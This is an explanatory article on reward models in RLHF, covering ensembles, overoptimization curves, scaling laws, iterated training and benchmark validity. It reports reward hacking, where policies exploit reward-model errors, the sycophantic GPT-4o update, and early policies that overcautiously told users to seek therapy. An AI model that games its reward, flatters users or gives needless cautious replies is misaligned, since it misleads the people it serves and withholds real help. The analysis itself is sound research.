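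On RewardBench, this raised the average result of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. It also brought reward models' rankings of 184 language models closer to human preferences. Reward models that strongly favored longer responses improved most, and those with little length bias changed little.

The correction assumes that quality is unrelated to length on average. If people prefer longer answers because they are more complete, the correction also subtracts some quality. Huang and colleagues also fit one curve to responses from many prompts, so offsets between prompts can distort it. For example, if the reward model scores answers to mathematics prompts high and those answers are long, some of that offset will be included in the estimated effect of length. Fitting the curve to scores centered by prompt would avoid this, but would require several responses to each prompt.

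### What averaging several models gains

The methods so far correct errors that a developer has identified. Averaging the scores of an ensemble, a group of reward models that judge the same quality, can also reduce unidentified errors if the models don't share them.

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five from their 25 reward models. They used single models and ensembles to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with the starting policy's summaries. The picks won 85.3% of comparisons when chosen by a single model, 87.3% when chosen by five models that shared a pretraining run, and 90% when chosen by five from different pretraining runs. Single models also did significantly worse than ensembles when a separate language model was the judge, on both summaries and helpful answers. Averaging the five scores was usually the best way to combine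 them, or close to it, while taking the minimum generally did worse.

But policies trained against an ensemble still had several of the flaws seen with single reward models, because the ensemble's members gave high scores to the same features. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote roughly 50% of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Lists were equally common among the responses people had preferred and those they had rejected, so people's choices gave little reason to favor them. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

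A little algebra shows why averaging can't fix this. Write each model's score as

$$r_i(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + e_i(x,y)$$

where $r^*$ is the score the response should have, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_i$ is an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ models still contains all of $b$, but its independent error has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$. Five models reduce the independent error by 55%, and it would take 100 to reduce it by 90%. If $b$ favors lists by one point, so does the average of any number of models.

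*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a corresponding result for the trained policy. As the average includes more reward models drawn from the same source, the best policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the source's average model. If that average is biased, the policy keeps the bias. The guarantee also weakens rapidly as the KL penalty $\beta$ shrinks. The worst-case bound contains a factor of up to $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest score in absolute value. With $M = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 100, so the bound is too loose to be useful for an ensemble of any practical size.

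Developers can also treat disagreement as a warning and give a lower total to responses that split the models. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this by subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean, but it made little difference compared with the mean alone. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among finished responses using a formula that gives extra weight to low scores:

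$$V(y) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lambda R_i(y)}\Big)$$

The $R_i$ are several ratings of one response, and a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. With $\lambda = 1$, ratings of 2 and 2 give a value of 2.0, but ratings of 4 and 0 give 0.67. Zou and colleagues report that raters disagreed less about the chosen responses, fewer results were very poor, and average quality was competitive. When human ratings are unavailable, they estimate disagreement by making small changes to a reward model's input.

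Like taking the minimum, such a formula works on separately trained models only if their scores share a zero point. Measuring disagreement also cannot reveal a flaw that all the models reward.

### A reward from user ratings in GPT-4o

Adding a reward to a combination that already works can make a model worse, as happened with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

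In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update discussed in the post added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says they can favor agreeable answers. It initially assessed that the update's changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

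A combined reward can favor a flattering answer even if the original reward model hasn't changed. Suppose the primary reward for a flattering answer is 0.5 lower than for a candid one, and the reward from user ratings is 0.8 higher. If the user ratings have half the weight of the primary reward, the candid answer scores 0.1 higher overall. If they have equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.3 higher. Even after standardizing the two rewards, the developer would still have to decide how much users' immediate approval should count.

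The added reward is a plausible but unproven cause. OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights or a test with the new signal removed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks several changes may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. Its user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they shared a bias with the reward they were meant to check.

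## What happens to the scores when a model is trained to raise them?

Training a policy against a reward model changes which responses the reward model scores. A reliability curve on held-out pairs measures calibration on responses from earlier policies, weighted by how often those policies wrote them. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, including ones the reward model overrates.

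Suppose all of a policy's responses are equally good, but one in 1,000 uses a trick that raises its score by 5 points. Only about two in 1,000 held-out pairs contain such a response, so the error hardly affects the ECE. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. With $\beta = 0.5$, responses that use the trick become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the others, and make up 96% of the trained policy's responses. The average score rises by 4.8 points, but the quality doesn't change.

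Bai and colleagues saw something like this early in their project. Many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The team concluded that it had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness.

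### Two reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Bai and colleagues tested when scores stop being reliable without paying for new human judgments. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. One set of runs used a 52-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, and the other used a reward model of the same size as the policy. Because separately trained reward models have different offsets, the team subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples before comparing scores.

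The scores from the training and test reward models agreed closely early in training. They began to separate after about 150,000 training samples, with the training reward model giving the higher average. Larger reward models were more robust to this training than smaller ones, and policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

This gap leaves out any error the two models share. As in an ensemble, each model's score is the score a response should have, plus a shared error $b$, plus the model's own error, $e_1$ or $e_2$. Training against the first model favors responses with a high $e_1$ and a high $b$, but $b$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The two models learned from the same crowdworkers, who often preferred answers with links to nonexistent web pages. If both models overrate such links, a policy can fill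 its answers with them without widening the gap. The gap is therefore a lower bound on how much the first model overrates the policy, as long as training has favored the shared errors too. It may not be a lower bound for a reward model trained on all the data, which would probably have smaller errors of its own.

### Predicted and measured Elo

Human judges can detect shared errors of this kind if they don't make them too. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of their final policies from different points in training, and calculated Elo scores from the workers' choices. By that measure, the policies improved a good deal during training, but significantly less than the reward model's scores predicted when converted to Elo points.

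The team gives three possible reasons. First, during training the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, but in the human test the models being compared wrote every reply. Second, score differences may not add up. If one snapshot scores 2 points above a second, and the second scores 2 points above a third, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first to the third 98% of the time. The true rate may be lower even if both 2-point predictions are right. Third, the reward model may overrate what the policy has learned to write.

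To find out why the predicted scores differed from the human results, the team ran the reward model on the conversations from the human test. Its average scores were then much closer to the human results, so the change of conversations explained a significant part of the gap. The team also used the reward model to pick the winner of each comparison and computed Elo scores from those picks, but this made little difference. Part of the gap remained because the reward model's choices differed from the crowdworkers' on the same pairs. Predicted scores can therefore be wrong for users even when the reward model ranks responses well, because users' conversations differ from those in training.

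### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Measuring the full course of overoptimization with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, optimized a policy's responses against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion.

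They measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Bai and colleagues had already noticed that the reward model's score rises roughly linearly with $d$, and suggested that this is because a small change to the policy changes the average score in proportion to its size. The KL divergence is zero at the starting policy and can't be negative, so it grows with the square of the change. The score therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

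For best-of-$n$, the divergence has a simple formula. Rank all the starting policy's possible responses by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, but the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$ at rank $u$. The average of $\ln(n u^{n-1})$ under that density is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

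For $n = 16$ this is $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$ nats (units of natural logarithm), so $d \approx 1.35$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value many papers had assumed. The formula gives too high a value when the same response can be sampled more than once. For example, a policy with only two equally likely responses can never move more than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however large $n$ is. The error hardly matters for long answers, since exact repeats are rare. If no response has a probability above one in 100,000, the paper's bound puts the error for best-of-16 below 0.005 nats.

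Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and these $\beta$s are unrelated to the KL penalty. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, which is zero when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these values back gives the peak heights.

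| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score peaks at $d =$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Height of the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain is back to zero at $d =$ | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(The best-of-$n$ peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum gold score.) With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, also invented, reinforcement learning peaks at $d \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a gold score of about 1.8.

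Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well.

Larger proxies raised the peak gold score. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small change in it has a large effect. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gold score from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely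 better than chance.

A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization as a result, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

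Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a much larger divergence. A limit of 10 nats is therefore very loose for best-of-$n$ but tight for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of divergence.

The gold score can't show what happens when the labels themselves are wrong. One of the test prompts was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, with scores of 0.90 and −0.34, a clear case of overoptimization. But best-of-30,000 chose an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Optimizing against the gold model itself would therefore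 have favored the wrong answer. The gold and proxy models also have the same architecture, so they may share errors that the gold score can't reveal. For both reasons, real quality could begin to fall earlier than these curves suggest.

### Selecting for errors

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores appears even if the reward model's errors are pure noise. Let $X$ be a response's true quality and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed, so that the reward model's score is $X + Z$. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

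$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and both average zero. Quality then accounts for $1/1.25 = 0.8$ of the variance in scores. The best of 16 responses has an average score of 1.97 but an average quality of 1.58, because selecting for a high score also selects for positive error. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

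With noise of this kind, quality rises by 0.8 for every point of score, however many responses the developer samples, so optimization improves quality less than it raises the score but never lowers quality. The gold scores in the experiment fell, so noise of this kind can't be the only cause. Gao and colleagues think the fall was mainly due to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and past some length the policy gets a higher score for a worse answer. On this reading, noise makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and distribution shift later makes it fall.

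### Does quality always fall in the end?

The same rise and fall has since appeared with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a rubric as the reward and tested it on different medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then slipped to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science version of the experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the pattern in best-of-$n$ on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is useful evidence because the answers are either right or wrong, so no second reward model has to judge them. With a pessimistic correction to the scores, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew.

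But an imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose only error is a constant offset can't make quality fall under best-of-$n$. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor the responses that optimization selects.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that average quality under best-of-$n$ changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose that responses are good only if they score between the median and the top 1%, or in the top 0.001%. The chance that best-of-$n$ picks a good response is then 49% at $n=1$, 90% at $n=10$, 1% at $n=1{,}000$ and nearly 100% at $n=1{,}000{,}000$,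 so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which may be true of many reward models.

If there is only one peak, it is fairly easy to find, and Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds it for best-of-$n$ and two related methods. The algorithm needs true quality ratings for a sample of responses, so developers can't locate the peak from the reward model's scores alone.

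### How far comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. A paper from September 2026 proposes one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a policy that moves at most $K$ nats, using what $M$ comparisons reveal, can't improve average quality by more than

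$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that could serve as an answer to a given prompt. The two terms in the minimum come from separate limits. Moving $K$ nats can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ even with perfect knowledge of quality. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so the most a policy can do is pick the best of those, and the best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean.

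In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, so doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats more. The returns are small, since going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 3%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The rule also fitted well when they drew labels at random from the gold model's probabilities, which changed a third of the labels.

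There is strong evidence that returns are roughly logarithmic, but the square root is less certain. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxies, which is statistically no worse than the square-root form, and it fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of adding comparisons on the same prompts. The team lists tests with human preferences and with trained policies as future work.

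Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple work out how far a KL-penalized policy can raise the reward model's own score. For each prompt, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies $r = \beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a constant, where $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. Averaging both sides over $\pi^*$, then over $\pi_0$, and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \beta\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big)$$

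This value is exact, whereas earlier theory gave an upper bound, and developers can estimate it from the starting policy's responses before training anything. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, it reduces to $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which is the square-root law again. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, for which the maximum is $1.92\sigma$. The best of 16 normal draws averages $1.77\sigma$, or 92% of that maximum.

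Their experiments on summarization and safety agree. Best-of-$n$ was on or near the limit at every divergence they tried, though the largest divergences took almost 10,000 samples per prompt. GRPO was well below the limit, as was PPO, the older reinforcement learning algorithm that Bai and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs so much more divergence than best-of-$n$. But a method that raises the score efficiently also reaches the reward model's errors sooner, so its efficiency doesn't make best-of-$n$ safer.

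Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give a formula for the true quality lost by training on an imperfect reward model. The formula gives a response overrated by $N$ points extra weight in proportion to $e^{N/\beta}$, which shows why small errors are dangerous when the penalty, set by $\beta$, is weak. An error of one point multiplies the weight by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. The researchers describe the loss itself as growing exponentially, which can be true only up to a point, since no policy can lose more than the difference in quality between the best and worst responses.

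### Collecting comparisons from the latest policy

The usual remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they kept some diversity by collecting data from several snapshots of the policy at once.

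The resulting policy was clearly better, but its reward model had also been trained on about 20% more data, and the team had improved the training settings. To control for both differences, they ran a test on helpfulness with two reward models. One was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses. The other was trained on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the initial model, best-of-$n$ sampling and the RLHF policies. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had been trained on the mixed data. The test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the RLHF policies' responses and how much from best-of-$n$, and Bai and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers probably got better as the project went on.

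The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of what to expect from repeated rounds. Gao and colleagues assume that each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$ and that a fresh reward model restores the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each time. Adding up the rounds gives

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4$, one round yields a gold score of 1.8 and four rounds yield 4.0. Under the formula, the gold score grows without limit as rounds are added, so the formula must fail at some point. The term in $\alpha$ doesn't change with the number of rounds, so new rounds don't reduce the loss from selecting on noise.

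Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, again with a gold reward model as the judge. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. A sample of the pooled data the size of a single round's did less well, but still far better than one round alone, which agrees with the controlled test at Anthropic.

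Wolf and colleagues also found that once a policy was badly overoptimized, continuing to train it in the next round often failed to fix it, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice, although it discards the earlier training.

Every round therefore requires new human judgments, a new reward model and another run of reinforcement learning. If developers pool the data, training the reward model takes more compute each round. The falling accuracy on Bai and colleagues' newer responses suggests that the judgments also get harder.

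New comparisons also help only if the labelers' choices show what a better response looks like. In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response and the conversation continued from there, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. More data of the same kind would not have fixed the policies that told everyone to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they planned to ask workers to choose the best response instead.

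## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better language model?

A more accurate reward model produces a better language model up to a point. Reward models that rank responses badly give bad results in every use that researchers have tested. Among those that rank responses fairly well, higher accuracy usually goes with better best-of-n results, but it predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The answer also depends on what "accurate" means, because most public benchmarks test whether a reward model recognizes correct answers, not whether it predicts what people prefer.

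### What the public benchmarks contain

RewardBench, from 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It contains pairs of responses to chat, safety and reasoning prompts from existing tests of language models. RM-Bench, also from 2024, reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses. In its hard pairs, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the strongest open reward models of early 2025, ranked 92% of the easy pairs correctly but only 54% of the hard ones.

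*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE; Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures preference and correctness separately. Its preference set contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena visitors on pairs of responses. Its correctness set contains 2,555 questions from five established tests, on subjects such as graduate-level science and programming, with 32 responses to each question. Known answers or automatic checks determine which responses are correct.

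For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions that people had typed into chatbots. Those people supplied only the questions, and the method for labeling responses varies by section. In the factuality section, two language models judged which answer was accurate, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of examples on which they disagreed. A program checks whether a response follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". For mathematics, the team treated the most common answer among many samples as correct, then checked every example by hand. To produce off-topic responses, the team had a language model answer a slightly altered question. The final section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one,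 and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers.

The last column of the next table gives the highest scores that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Four of the five come from an experimental 8-billion-parameter reward model built by their company, Skywork AI. The fifth, for PPE correctness, comes from a group of language models that they used as joint judges. Reward models released in 2026 may have beaten these scores.

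| Benchmark | What decides the right answer | Score from guessing | Highest score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly correctness, in domains with known answers | 50% | 97.8% |
| RM-Bench | Correctness, with style and length varied | 50% | 96.0% |
| PPE, preference | Votes by Chatbot Arena visitors | 50% | 79.8% |
| PPE, correctness | Known answers and automatic checks | 50% | 89.6% |
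| RewardBench 2 | Programs, language models and the researchers | About 25% | 86.5% |

Only the PPE votes record what members of the public prefer. Because voters disagree, 79.8% may be close to the highest score possible.

A reward model can predict human preferences well but correctness badly. On the hard prompts in PPE's preference set, a simple rule that favors longer responses matched 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than a 340-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. On the correctness set, the same rule averaged 46%, which is worse than guessing. Training data also affects which benchmarks a reward model does well on. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes did best on PPE's votes, at 69.4%, but got only 52.2% on RewardBench 2. The one trained on a mixture built for the open language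 model OLMo 2 got 63.1% on PPE's votes and 66.7% on RewardBench 2.

High scores on RewardBench have become hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not come with consistent gains on seven newer tests. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Their 17 reward models included three trained on reversed labels, and RewardBench scores ranged from 22% to 89%. Almost any two sensible tests will agree on models that differ so widely. Developers usually have to choose among good models, on which the tests agree much less.

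### Evidence that accuracy helps

In the largest study of best-of-n, Malik and colleagues used a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each prompt, they took the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest and measured its quality. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its top-scored responses was 0.87.

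Most of those seven tests have right answers, so the result mainly shows that a reward model that is good at recognizing correct answers to one set of questions is also good at it on another. The team deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward model less to decide and made the results less informative. The correlation may therefore be lower for the language models that developers use today.

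Frick and colleagues tested the link with human judges. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then used each of nine reward models to label preferred and rejected responses, and trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without scoring new responses during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained models blind and cast 12,190 votes.

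The resulting ratings ran from 1172 to 1216 Elo points, compared with 1178 for the unmodified policy. The best of the nine trained policies would beat the worst about 56% of the time, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings better than correctness did. In their published scores, the correlation with the ratings is about 0.71 for accuracy on hard prompts and 0.60 for average correctness. With nine reward models, that difference could easily be chance, and the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

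Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They trained two policies against each of four Skywork reward models, two older and two new, and averaged the results on four tests of chat quality. They also measured how often the new reward models agreed with people on an internal test set.

| Reward model | PPE votes | Internal human test | Llama 3.1 8B after training | Qwen2.5 7B after training |
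|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, 8 billion parameters | 62.2% | – | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27 billion | 63.6% | – | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, 4 billion | 69.5% | 75.6% | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8 billion | 77.3% | 81.2% | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The reward models rank in the same order in every column. RewardBench would have misled a developer because it ranks the older 27-billion-parameter model (94.3%) above the new 4-billion one (93.4%). But the gains are not proportional to accuracy. For the Qwen policy, the 1.4-point accuracy gap between the two older models corresponded to a 3.1-point difference after training, while the 7.8-point gap between the two new ones corresponded to a 2.1-point difference.

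This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from four reward models by one developer. The new models differ from the old in training data as well as accuracy, and the team drew the training prompts from its own preference data. Language models grade the four chat tests, so nobody has checked with people whether the policies improved as much as the table suggests.

### Similar accuracy, different results

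Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the stand-in for human judgment and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured what share of the possible gain a policy achieved when trained on the substitute. For example, if training on the stand-in raises the policy's average score from the stand-in by 2 points, and training on the substitute raises that same score by 1, the share is 50%.

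A substitute's accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. A correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation in the share unexplained, so policies trained on equally accurate substitutes could differ widely on it. Overoptimization also varied between stand-ins. One stand-in's score hardly fell however strongly the team optimized with best-of-n, while another's fell for nearly every substitute.

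These reward models are unusually alike, because they share an architecture and differ only in random label errors. Reward models used in practice also differ in base model and in what their labellers cared about, so their accuracy could predict results less well. The 90 pairings come from only ten models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent results.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy predicted the language model's performance less well with PPO than with best-of-n. They trained the same Tulu policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models, then averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

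| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with training prompts like the policy's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

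Among the nine in the top row, the benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. A reward model that scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2 produced the best policy, while the one that scored 68.7 produced a slightly worse one. The highest-scoring of all 17 reward models, at 72.9, made the best picks in best-of-16 but raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should start from the same line of models as the policy. They advise developers to retrain a top-scoring reward model using its recipe rather than download the finished model. This advice is sensible for their set-up, but it can't be a general law, because a Llama-based reward model raised a Qwen policy from 40.0 to 52.3 in the Skywork experiment. The scale of the scores may also have contributed to the gap that Malik and colleagues found, since a fixed KL penalty has a stronger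 effect when the reward model's scores are smaller. The gap remained when they tried a weaker penalty, but the two values (0.05 and 0.0325) are close together. They also reported only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any harm from training for too long.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that moderately accurate reward models produce better language models than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models, the largest with about 770 million parameters, to write long answers to factual questions. They saved their reward models at many points in training, when accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% on relevance, 64% to 77% on factuality and 44% to 70% on completeness. On all three, the best language models came from reward models with accuracy somewhere below the top of the range.

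Three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, evaluated the policies in this experiment. They were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, so a policy that they scored lower may not have been worse. The team also searched over many combinations of accuracy and training length. If the results are noisy, the best combination will often fall in the middle by luck. The experiment does show that the most accurate checkpoint isn't guaranteed to be the best one to train on, but it gives little reason to prefer a less accurate reward model.

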